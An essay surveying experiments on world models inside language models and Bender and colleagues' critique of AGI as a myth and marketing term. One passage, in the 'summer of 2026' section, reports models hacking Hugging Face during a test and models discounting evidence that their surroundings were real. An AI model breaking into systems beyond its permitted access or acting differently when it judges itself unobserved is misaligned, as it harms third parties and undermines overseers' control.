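*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used both methods to test the suspicion that language models only memorize “surface statistics”, a suspicion it traces partly to Bender and Koller. The test used the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own, and trapped discs change color. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that one move can flip discs in several directions, so a square's color may change many times after someone plays there.

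The network, Othello-GPT, was a small model similar to GPT-2, with a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on championship games, of which they had about 140,000. Neither version received a picture of the board, the rules, or even the information that square C4 is next to B4.

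The version trained on random games ranked an illegal move first only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorization, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that begin with one specific opening move, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on games absent from its training data was 0.02%.

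They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, misclassifying at least 20% of squares, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. A slightly more complex probe, with two layers, got only 1.7% of squares wrong at the network's seventh layer. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network, so its accuracy on the trained one could not have come from the probe alone.

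In the editing test, Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed, say from white to black. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 mistakes, counting illegal moves included and legal moves left out. If the edits had made no difference, the average would have been 2.68. In another 1,000 cases, the average was 0.06, and memory of past games cannot explain that result because no legal game could produce the edited boards.

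In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that the network records squares as “mine”, “yours” or “empty” relative to the player about to move. “Mine” switches between black and white on every turn, which explains why the earlier linear probes for fixed colors had failed. With these relative labels, they could control the network's moves by simply adding and subtracting activations. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard repeated the test with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

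A network of this kind can learn more than surface statistics from training on sequences. But Othello is an unusually favorable case, because the moves completely determine the state of the board, and predicting legal moves reliably requires keeping track of it. Ordinary text describes a much larger world much less completely, and a model can often predict the next word without keeping track of the situation the text describes.

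### What Anthropic traced in Claude

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied the internal activity of a commercial chatbot model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a method called circuit tracing. According to Keller and Eisenmann's summary, the method describes the network's activity in terms of features, which are patterns across many neurons that each correspond to one recognizable concept. The researchers then draw a graph of how features feed into one another to produce a particular output.

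When they asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph showed the model going from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. A memorized association between Dallas and Austin would not have required the step through Texas. When the model wrote rhyming verse, it identified the rhyme pattern and some candidate words before it produced the first word of the new line. Hanna and Bender's phrase "predicting words from other words" leaves out this kind of preparation.

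Tracing works for only some prompts, because people have to label and group the features by hand, and some features make no sense to anyone. The Dallas graph shows that the model can reason in two steps, but not how often it does so or what happens on the prompts where tracing fails.

### A street map with impossible streets

The most serious evidence against world models comes from a group around Keyon Vafa at Harvard. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) begins by showing that legal moves are a poor test of whether a model has a world model. Its example is a version of Connect-4 in which players fill a board of seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

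For a harder test, they turned taxi journeys in Manhattan into lists of compass directions, each starting with the origin and destination. The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They trained one network on shortest routes, one on shortest routes under varying traffic, and one on random routes. All three did very well on the usual measures. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and a linear probe could identify the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time. The shortest-route network found the true shortest path between new pairs of places in 97% of cases.

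Vafa and colleagues' new test uses the fact that if two routes end at the same corner and have the same destination, any continuation that is legal after one must be legal after the other. A perfect network would score 1. The shortest-route network scored 0.10, the traffic network 0.05 and the random-wandering network 0.50. The researchers also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-wandering network's routes. It contained streets labeled northwest that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the reconstructed map stayed close to the real one, so they concluded that the network's problems went beyond occasional errors.

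This matters when a route includes detours. When the researchers forced a different legal turn at 1% of steps, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to about two-thirds, and with detours at half the steps it fell to zero. The network trained on random wandering still produced valid routes 74% of the time when random detours replaced three-quarters of its turns.

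They gave eight general-purpose language models a related test, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the arrangement. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often accepted a further statement after one set and not the other, and it scored 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. A version of Qwen 1.5 had the highest consistency score, 0.53. All eight models are now old, but none was a small model built for an experiment.

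### Good orbits, wrong gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions by fitting ellipses to their paths. Isaac Newton later found the law of gravity, which explains the ellipses and much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn the law. They trained one with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences, about 20 billion tokens. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

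They then trained the network a little further, to output the gravitational force on a planet, and supplied the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system. Newton's law says that

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. If the network had been using something like this law to predict orbits, a few examples should have been enough. Its forces were poor. After more training on a larger set of simulated systems, the researchers used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described the network's answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), in which distance does not appear at all. A comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly led to Newton's law every time.

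Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network had learned separate rules of thumb for separate tasks. They found something similar in Othello. When they trained networks further to draw the board, the drawings often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. The networks had kept as much information about the board as was necessary to predict moves.

They also cite two groups that looked inside networks and found what both called a “bag of heuristics”, one in Othello-GPT and the other in language models doing arithmetic. For the sum 36 + 59, for example, one rule might favor answers in the nineties and another might favor answers ending in 5. Together they would give the right answer, 95, though neither rule is a method of addition. With enough overlapping rules, a network could be right nearly all the time and still fail on a sum the rules don't cover.

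### Replies from 2026

In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the random-wandering taxi network, the one behind the map with flyovers, and found a good map inside it. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the activations at least 90% of the time. They also tested whether changing the taxi's position in the activations would change its route. When the taxi was one turn from its goal, they changed the activations to those for a different intersection, also one turn away but in another direction. The network's output was the right turn for the new position in 93% of 200 trials, compared with none without the edit and 8% when they substituted random intersections. A separate set of activations indicated the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely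 reached distant goals.

The network made mistakes because it lost track of the taxi's position. It represents about 4,500 intersections with 1,600 numbers per layer, so the patterns for different intersections overlap. Late in a long ride, with the goal still far off, the signal for the true position weakens, and the pattern for another intersection can become stronger. The network may then make a turn that is legal at that other intersection but illegal at the taxi's real position. This also weakens the 2024 study's comparison with random errors, because errors caused by losing track of the position aren't random.

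When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct position, the network's score on the same-corner test rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and its success with detours rose from 63% to 72%, but many failures remained. The map also had gaps, as a test that edited individual streets showed. The activations moved most strongly to the correct next intersection for only 77% of the streets.

Their defense also covers only one of the three networks, as their own measurements show.

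| Training routes | Same-corner score (Vafa and colleagues) | Intersections readable at least 90% of the time (Beckmann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 12.7% |
| Shortest, with varying traffic | 0.05 | 17.1% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 99.6% |

The network that found the shortest path 97% of the time had one of the worst maps. Shortest routes use a limited set of streets in predictable ways, so a network can learn them without learning the city's layout. Random routes include the odd turns and dead ends that a useful map needs. If the same is true of language, the quality of a chatbot's model of a subject may depend on whether people have written about it from many angles, and the chatbot's success on common questions will not show how good that model is.

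Two other groups re-examined the orbits. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) that the extra training in the 2025 study destroyed the knowledge it was meant to measure. They repeated the experiment using a linear probe on the unchanged network. The probe's estimates of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values on unfamiliar systems, compared with 0.05 for the network after extra training. That training had weakened the activations for speed and distance but not those for mass. The star had the same mass throughout the extra training data, so fitting the data hardly required the network to preserve a general law.

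In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the original network's failure to its design. That network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so at the start of training its representations of neighboring points were no more alike than those of distant points. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and varied how many past positions the network could use. With only two, a linear probe recovered the force almost perfectly (R² of 0.999, where 1 is perfect). With 100, it recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly but the force less well (R² of about 0.9). The network that used 100 positions made better predictions.

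So a network with a long history behaves more like Kepler than Newton. It has a model of its world, though not the one physicists wanted, and the ellipse is the better choice for predicting orbits. This result also weakens the case made by Internò and colleagues. If the force is fairly easy to read from a network that seems to work by fitting ellipses, then reading it with a correlation of 0.91 doesn't prove that a network uses Newton's law. Internò and colleagues did not edit the force inside the network to see whether the predicted orbit changed, the kind of test that made the Othello and taxi results convincing.

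### Two objections to machine understanding

In their July 2026 chapter, Keller and Eisenmann argue that many denials of understanding in language models rest on two mistakes. One is to assume that a simple training objective can produce only simple processing. The ethicist David Leslie, for example, inferred that models lack “semantics and ontology” from the fact that they predict likely text. Keller and Eisenmann offer evolution as a counterexample, since it in effect rewards only survival and reproduction but has produced animals that defend territory and form friendships. A process that optimizes for one thing can create other goals and abilities if they help. Othello-GPT is a clear example, because its training rewarded only correct next moves and it still developed an internal representation of the board.

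This reply shows that complex processing is possible, but the experiments have to show where it exists. The reply is effective against the parrot paper's phrase about stitching together linguistic forms, but less so against the octopus argument, which was about what information the training data contains. A network cannot learn something that leaves no trace in its data, however sophisticated the learning process is.

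The other mistake, in their view, is to treat thought as all or nothing. They cite the psychologist Tomer Ullman, who gave GPT-3.5 a classic test of whether it understands other people's beliefs. Somebody finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the model has to say what that person thinks is inside. GPT-3.5 passed. When Ullman made the bag transparent, it often failed to account for the person being able to see the popcorn, and he concluded that such models probably have no grasp of other minds. Later researchers found that many of these errors disappeared once the text spelled out what a transparent bag implies. The model seems to have had at least as much trouble working out what the person could see as reasoning about the person's beliefs.

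Keller and Eisenmann are right that a single failure does not prove that an ability is missing, since people also have such abilities to different degrees. But the degree still has to be measured, and success on the familiar version of a test may be weak evidence of it. Keller and Eisenmann also report Chen and colleagues' 2026 distinction between understanding as ability and understanding as having a good internal model. The shortest-route taxi network performed very well despite having a very poor internal model, at least until it had to take a detour.

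### World models written in symbols

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, has campaigned for nearly a decade for AI systems that use explicit, symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, a post of September 3, 2026, he welcomed a new OpenAI model for doing that. The organization behind the ARC puzzles had reported that Astra, while working through unfamiliar interactive puzzles, recorded the state of each one in a compact notation, including the current level, the direction a central hub was facing and the lengths of the moving parts. It also worked out which control did what.

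Unlike the board inside Othello-GPT, these models are written out in symbols, so a person can compare them with the puzzle without training a probe. They also apply to situations the system has just encountered, whereas Othello-GPT needed millions of games to learn its one board. Marcus had long held that language models lacked anything like them, so acknowledging them was a considerable concession, although he presented it as vindication.

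Marcus added that nobody outside OpenAI knew how robust the ability was, and called that "THE key question". He expected more trouble with open-ended real-world tasks than with the puzzles, which have clear rules and give clear feedback. The taxi experiments suggest testing robustness by changing the rules halfway through a puzzle, or reaching the same position by two different routes, and checking whether the notes and the moves still agree. Marcus called the post very tentative, and it reports no such test.

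### Why a world model would not supply an intent

If a network uses a world model, that explains how it can be right about cases outside its training data. It also helps predict when the network will fail, as with the taxi that loses its place late in a long ride. Both matter to people who rely on a chatbot. Researchers have found evidence of world models in Othello-GPT and, more patchily, in Claude, so the parrot paper's general denial of them no longer holds.

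None of this evidence refutes Bender's claim about communicative intent. Meaning in Bender and Koller's sense requires a purpose, and a system can contain an accurate map without having a purpose. A car's satellite navigation contains a far better map of Manhattan than any of the taxi networks do and uses it to give correct directions, but nobody thinks it wants the driver to arrive. Similarly, Othello-GPT keeps track of the board but is not trying to tell anyone about it.

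Claude's rhymes come a little closer to communicative intent, because a word chosen in advance shapes the words before it, as a goal would. But aiming for a rhyme is different from aiming to tell someone something. Researchers could look for activations that track what a particular reader already believes and adjust the reply accordingly. Finding them would refute another of the parrot paper's claims, that a language model's text isn't based on any model of the reader's state of mind. Bender could still answer that sales scripts and forms can also be tailored to what the reader knows, and that the intent behind them belongs to the people who wrote them.

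## Why does Bender call AGI a myth rather than a distant goal?

Bender calls AGI a myth because she thinks there is nothing in particular to reach, whereas people who call it a distant goal argue only about when it will be reached. Besides her argument about form and meaning, which concerns the machines, she has developed a case against the concept itself with Hanna and with Timnit Gebru. That case combines claims about words, history, money and political power. These claims need separate tests, because AGI could still be possible even if the concept has a bad history or its sponsors are greedy.

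### One name for many programs

The mathematician John McCarthy coined “artificial intelligence” for a grant proposal to fund a summer project at Dartmouth College in 1956. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls it a marketing term even then. McCarthy and three colleagues needed a label that would tie together the varied problems they hoped to work on and appeal to a funder. They also wanted distance from the neighboring field of cybernetics. Bender and Hanna, in *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, add that McCarthy wanted to exclude the pioneer of cybernetics, Norbert Wiener.

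People now apply the label "AI" to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, transcribe speech, recommend products, match faces and generate text. They even apply it to software that supposedly tells from a photograph whether someone is a criminal. Bender argues that the shared name is part of the sales pitch. A single system that did all these jobs would seem able to learn anything, but these are separate systems and "all purpose-built". Calculators are far better than people at arithmetic, yet nobody sells them as AI, as Guillaud (2025) reports in *IA, la grande escroquerie* from Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con*.

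Bender is right about the protein program and the chess engine, which share little beyond some components. Her argument is weaker for chatbots, because a single model now translates, summarizes, writes software and proves theorems with the same parameters. Its developers trained it for many of those tasks, but they did not build a separate model for each. "AI" can still be an incoherent category even if one product in it is unusually broad.

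### Intelligence and race science

Bender also objects to the label because she considers human intelligence an ill-defined concept that rests on race science and on the idea that one number can represent a person's cognitive abilities. Her source is Stephen Jay Gould's *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), a history of attempts to rank people by skull size and then by IQ. When Microsoft researchers reported “sparks” of AGI in GPT-4 in 2023, they took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by 52 academics. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson had drafted that statement in response to the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a book notorious for its claims about race and IQ.

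This history is a reason to look for inherited assumptions, but it can't show that every later use of the concept is unsound. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed the statistics of correlation while promoting eugenics, and researchers now use correlation to document racial discrimination. Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence does not mention people. Bender's objection is stronger against reducing many abilities to one score. GPT-5 scored 57% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, which combines its fairly strong mathematics and its inability to store new memories into one number, although no human has a profile like that.

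The Dartmouth proposal conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Bender says that calling this a conjecture let the proposers avoid supporting it, and that they then argued from the “unfounded assumption” that learning and intelligence are computable. They had little evidence for that assumption in 1955. Programs have since done many of the things people then considered examples of intelligence, which gives the assumption some support, though only for the abilities tested and only if performance counts as evidence of intelligence. A research program also doesn't need proof in advance that it will succeed. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible in principle needs an argument beyond the lack of proof that it is possible.

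### Three senses of “general”

Bender, drawing on work by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, distinguishes three things AI researchers mean by generality. The first is the everyday technical sense, in which a spam filter generalizes if it works on emails its developers did not use to build it. The second describes a general-purpose algorithm. The same kind of network might learn to sort emails from one set of data and X-rays from another, although each trained copy does only one job. The third is a "general learning algorithm" that could learn as flexibly as people do.

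Bender does not object to spam filters that work on new mail, but she calls the search for a humanlike learner “far more problematic”. This is partly because researchers replace it with something easier to produce, such as a very large collection of images or a bundle of language tasks, and then announce progress on “visual understanding” or “natural language understanding”. Raji and colleagues criticize this practice in detail.

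However, the list omits the kind of generality that made chatbots famous. A chatbot is one trained system that does many tasks, including odd combinations that nobody listed beforehand. This is more general than a reusable algorithm but less flexible than a human learner. Morris and colleagues try to grade this kind of generality without assuming that any general learning algorithm exists. A critic could dismiss the humanlike learner as a fantasy and still find that chatbots keep handling a wider range of tasks.

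### Wishful mnemonics

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics", the misleading names that AI researchers gave to parts of their programs. A researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott recommended calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it understood something.

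Bender and Inie make the same complaint about the terms “reasoning”, “chain of thought” and “hallucinating”, and about sentences in which ChatGPT “helps” students. They cite research in which people associated “artificial intelligence” with more competence than “decision support systems” or “sophisticated statistical models”. They propose discussing what people use a system for. They would call a model “good for” drafting letters rather than “good at” it, because “good at” suggests that the model has a skill.

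The renaming test is useful for the term "AGI". If OpenAI's charter promised to build "G0034", readers would have to rely on the rest of the definition, about outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, and would soon ask which work and who decides. But some claims still hold after renaming. A model solves more problems when it writes a chain of thought, even if that chain is called "intermediate text".

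McDermott also allowed that a program might deserve its name, since he wrote that such a researcher begs the question “until proven innocent”. Bender and Inie rule this out because they don't accept even flawless performance as proof.

### Who benefits from the idea

In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender mostly discuss what happens when people take the idea seriously. They argue that people start to see a program that predicts words as an answer to social problems. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has suggested that AI can help solve traffic and homelessness. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested that AI could end all disease within five to ten years. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has said people shouldn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change.

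They also call AGI a cover for abandoning the social contract. The investor Marc Andreessen expects AI to “crash wages” but make goods almost free. Sam Altman has proposed “universal basic compute”, in which everybody would own a small share of access to the machine. Hanna and Bender find it absurd to suppose that a turn at directing a supercomputer would meet a person's needs. They add that promises of AGI helped motivate both Stargate, the huge data-center project announced at the White House in January 2025, and a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed that year. (The Senate later removed the ban.)

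According to In These Times' *What's Really Artificial About AI is AI Itself*, *The AI Con* argues that hype frightens workers into compliance and steers venture capital toward any company that can attach "AI" to its name. UW Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) quotes Bender as saying that companies use "AI" to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money".

Much of this criticism would be just as strong if AGI were real and due in 2030. Acting on Schmidt's argument would still put the climate at risk, and acting on Andreessen's would still leave people without wages until the promised abundance arrived. Hanna and Bender have shown that AGI is a convenient promise, but its convenience doesn't help to answer whether anyone can keep it.

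### The TESCREAL argument

Money alone does not explain why people want to build a machine they cannot define. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), which Hanna and Bender recommend to their readers, Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres point to the influence of seven movements. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for example, want to use technology to exceed the limits of human biology, while longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the far future. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* presents these seven movements as the beliefs of the people spending billions on AGI.

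Gebru and Torres argue that the bundle descends from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They cite Julian Huxley, who popularized the word “transhumanism” in the 1950s and was a leading member of the British eugenics movement. They see in both the same ambition to replace ordinary people with something supposedly better, and the same readiness to rank minds. Gebru and Bender repeat the link to transhumanism and eugenics in their 2026 essay on AI hype.

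Some of the connections are easy to confirm. Goertzel, whose book gave AGI its name, also wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*. But the bundle groups people who want opposite things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, whereas Ray Kurzweil looks forward to it. Many engineers who work on chatbots belong to none of the seven movements, and people can donate to malaria charities on the advice of effective altruists without sharing Huxley's opinions.

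Gebru and Torres make a better argument that doesn't depend on where the idea of AGI came from. Engineers test a product against its stated use, as they test a bridge for a stated load. A system meant to do anything has no defined uses to test against, so nobody can test it properly for safety. They conclude that researchers should build systems for defined tasks. This is a serious reason not to want AGI, though an odd one to give if AGI could never exist.

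### The summer of 2026

Gebru and Bender (2026) applied the critique to the news in *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, published in MIT Technology Review on September 22. The essay followed several months of dramatic announcements. In the spring, Anthropic had said its Claude Mythos model was better than most security experts at finding software flaws. Then OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, “proudly” according to Gebru and Bender, and Meta did so reluctantly. Both Anthropic and OpenAI announced mathematical breakthroughs. Finally, the engineer Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing toward self-improving superintelligence.

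Gebru and Bender argue that these events were largely marketing rather than civilization-changing advances. They say that experts who examined the hacking cases found poor security practices, and that the mathematics was less novel than it looked (a judgment they made before the proofs of October and November). They object most to phrases such as “rogue model”, which advertise the software as superhuman and shift responsibility from the company to its product.

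Richard Seymour reads the Hugging Face case the same way in a Jacobin article summarized in Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026). OpenAI had connected the models to tools and relaxed their restrictions to see what they could do, so the models did what people had set them up to do. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport likewise calls the experiments reckless.

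Bad security explains how the software reached the outside world, but not how it then broke into another company, which takes some skill, whatever one calls it. In its September assessment of its own four cases, Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration for connecting the models to the internet, but it also found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A company can be responsible for an accident and still have a capable product.

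In her November interview with El Español, Bender said that talk of AGI and thinking machines only diverts attention, and that laws should regulate what companies do in areas such as privacy, fraud, cybercrime and the environmental effects of data centers. She thinks people need protection from other people who operate AI, not from “a magic thinking machine”. Such laws would be worth having whether AGI is near, distant or meaningless.

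### Can something undefined be far away?

In one sentence, Hanna and Bender write that the term "AGI" lacks a precise meaning and "certainly does not refer to any particular imminent technology". They come close to saying both that the term means nothing definite and that AGI is not near, but the second claim has no definite meaning if the first is true.

Bender can reject the claim that AGI is close without defining AGI herself. She can ask the people making the claim to say what is close, and dismiss it until they do. Similarly, if a preacher announces that the Great Renewal is coming but won't say what it is, a listener can reasonably reply that nothing the preacher has pointed to is about to happen. The listener doesn't have to define the Great Renewal first, because they are denying that the preacher has made a prediction.

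But some people do define AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, list ten abilities and a way to score them, so whether a system is near 100% is a factual question. Complaints about how loosely Altman or Mark Zuckerberg talks about AGI don't affect the answer. A critic has to argue about the abilities instead, or about whether the tests measure them.

A term can also be useful without a precise boundary. Nobody can name the day on which a child becomes an adult, but a toddler is plainly a long way off. A machine that could do any job people do at a computer, and learn new jobs as quickly as they do, would count as AGI under most definitions. Bender could reply that everyone recognizes the progression from child to adult, even if the boundary is vague, whereas the people who discuss AGI can't agree on whether to measure breadth, speed of learning or profit. That is a fair reply, and it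 makes a forecast of AGI nearly worthless unless the forecast defines the term.

### Does a motive to exaggerate make a claim false?

Bender and Hanna open *The AI Con* by calling AI a con that people are selling in order to line certain pockets, as El País reports. Companies do gain from sounding close to AGI. Logicians would point out that this can't make the claim false, since a shopkeeper who profits from saying that the milk is fresh may be selling fresh milk. It does change how much the claim is worth as evidence, and probability theory gives the size of the change:

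odds after the claim = odds before × P(claim if true) / P(claim if false)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a laboratory has built a certain kind of system. A cautious laboratory would announce such a system 90% of the time if it had one and 10% of the time if it didn't, so its announcement multiplies the odds by 9 and raises the chance to 69%. If a laboratory eager for investment would make the announcement 90% of the time in either case, the chance stays at 20%. The motive makes the announcement useless as evidence, but it isn't a reason to lower the chance below 20%.

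Commercial interest is a reason to ignore press releases and look for evidence that does not depend on trusting the company. For example, outside groups run their own tests, and a proof-checking program gives the same result no matter who paid for the proof. Critics also have books and podcasts to sell, so their arguments should be judged by evidence that does not depend on trusting them.

Bender told El Español that warnings of catastrophe are an economic strategy, though they are harder to explain as salesmanship. She said that “doomers”, who expect AI to kill everyone, tell the same story as “boosters”, who expect it to solve every problem. Both present an all-powerful machine as inevitable and imminent. Seymour uses Lee Vinsel's word “criti-hype” for criticism that feeds the excitement. In an interview with Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, Gebru called the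 companies' position “a ploy for regulatory capture”, meaning an attempt to get rules that suit them in place of liability under existing law.

This may describe some executives, but it fits other people badly. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, and Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic. Yudkowsky has argued that states should be willing to bomb data centers that violate an international ban. Hanna and Bender misdescribe this as a plan for data centers that a superintelligence has taken over. No company would use Yudkowsky's proposal as advertising. He also doesn't think superintelligence is inevitable; if he did, a ban would be pointless.

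The critics' best answer drops the claim of a deliberate con. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* suggests that the industry has spread its myth so successfully that it now believes it. Newport also thinks the belief is sincere at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that sincerity makes it more dangerous, because people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage along the way. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that those who have warned most loudly about AGI have done as much as anybody to speed the industry up, a point that doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

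In Prospect, Bender complains that reporters treat people inside the industry as the experts on whether AI will end the world and put everybody else in what the article calls the “sceptics box”. Engineers who build a system do learn how it behaves, but building it gives them no special knowledge of labor markets, law or what intelligence is.

### Measuring without a theory of intelligence

Bender doubts that anyone can measure progress toward something based on such a poor concept. But the history of science gives some reason to try. Instrument makers sold good thermometers in the early 1700s, more than a century before physicists could explain what temperature was, and measurements from thermometers helped physicists work out the explanation.

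Mercury and alcohol thermometers gave slightly different measurements of how much hotter one bath was than another, but they showed the same bath as hotter, which suggested that both were measuring one real quantity. Tests of language models provide weaker evidence of a single underlying quantity, because the one factor that Krakauer found behind their scores may largely reflect newer models scoring higher than older ones.

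Individual abilities are easier to test than general intelligence. Bender and Inie propose saying what a system is good for, which is almost a description of such a test. A hospital that wants to translate discharge notes can have bilingual nurses count the serious errors per hundred notes, for the software and for human translators, and choose whichever makes fewer. It doesn't need a theory of intelligence or an opinion about whether the software understands Spanish. From enough results like this, people could learn most of what they need to know about which jobs a system can do.

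Adding the results together and calling the total general intelligence creates a difficulty, because the total depends on how much each ability counts. GPT-5 scored 57% when Hendrycks and colleagues gave memory storage a weight of 10%. If they had given it 30% and divided the rest equally among the other abilities, the same system would have scored 44%.

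## Who says that AGI has already arrived, and on what grounds?

People who say that AGI has already arrived usually point to the range of things a single system can do, rather than adding up scores, and argue that we shouldn't demand more of it than of a person. A few researchers made the claim in 2023. By September 2026 the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia were making it too, but with much less argument to support it.

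### The claims of 2023

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a long report that described an early version of GPT-4 as an early and still incomplete form of AGI. They gave the model unusual tasks rather than relying on standard published tests, which are easier to prepare for. For example, they asked it to draw a unicorn in a programming language meant for technical diagrams, and it produced a crude but recognizable animal. But the researchers chose which examples to print, and outsiders could not search the training data for similar drawings.

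Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig went further that October in an essay for the magazine Noema. They wrote that ChatGPT and its rivals had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They compared them with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but general-purpose, and expected people to look back on the chatbots of 2023 in the same way, even though those chatbots invented court cases and made mistakes in simple arithmetic. In their view, a machine without any such flaws would be a superintelligence, and building one was a separate project.

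In *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, an episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2023) read Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay aloud and objected as they went. The essay lists five kinds of generality: topics, tasks, modalities (such as images and sound), languages and "instructability", the ability to follow instructions the model has not seen before. In one example, the model is told that "equiantonyms" are opposites with the same number of letters, such as "open" and "shut", and is asked for some.

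Bender and Hanna replied that answering questions, summarizing and telling stories are all one task, continuing a string of text, which people interpret differently each time. These tasks do share a format, but by the same reasoning all written exams are one task, putting marks on paper. Their stronger objection was that the essay described its tasks too loosely. “Translating language”, for example, doesn't specify the inputs, the correct outputs or how to score them. They also called the claim about modalities a “citation to the future” because it concerned what models could handle in principle. Part of that claim now holds in practice, since leading chatbots accept images and sound.

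*Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023), a reply written with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, accused the two of “an epic act of goal-post shifting”. The original essay had claimed that models were competent at nearly any measurable task that people can do in language. Marcus and Davis answered that a nine-year-old could beat the models at five-digit multiplication and that the models could not reliably follow the rules of chess. The multiplication example is now out of date because a chatbot can run a program to get the product.

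Their comparison with graphics chips has held up better. Engineers designed those chips for video games and later found them useful for mining cryptocurrency and training neural networks, yet nobody calls them intelligent. Being useful beyond its original purpose is therefore not enough to make something intelligent. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could answer that somebody had to write new software for each new use of the chips, whereas a chatbot can take on a new job from a sentence of English.

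Agüera y Arcas still holds the view, and in September 2026 he told Musser, “We got AGI when we started to have language.” He treats generality and level of skill as independent, so he counts a pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models as general though barely articulate. He suggests that language is “AGI-complete”, meaning that a system which masters it can go on to an open-ended range of tasks. Musser points out that people who lose their language to brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division between language and other abilities. No list of errors can refute his position, but only because the claim is weak. If a barely articulate system qualifies, an employer or a government learns almost nothing about what the system can do from hearing that AGI has arrived.

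### Bender and Bubeck on one stage

On March 25, 2025, Bubeck, who had by then moved to OpenAI, debated Bender at the Computer History Museum in California on whether language models understand or only mimic their training data. According to the museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender said that the claim that models understand is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, and that the data needed to check it must not be hidden. Otherwise, a good answer may show only how closely the system models its training text.

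Bubeck agreed that benchmarks do not show understanding. He thought people could judge it only by talking to a system and probing how deep it could go, and he called understanding "in the eye of the beholder". Bender's work on how readers supply meaning is a reason to distrust this method, because the person probing the system is also the most exposed to the illusion of understanding. Her demand for open data is reasonable, but researchers can partly get around closed data by setting problems that nobody had written down when training ended.

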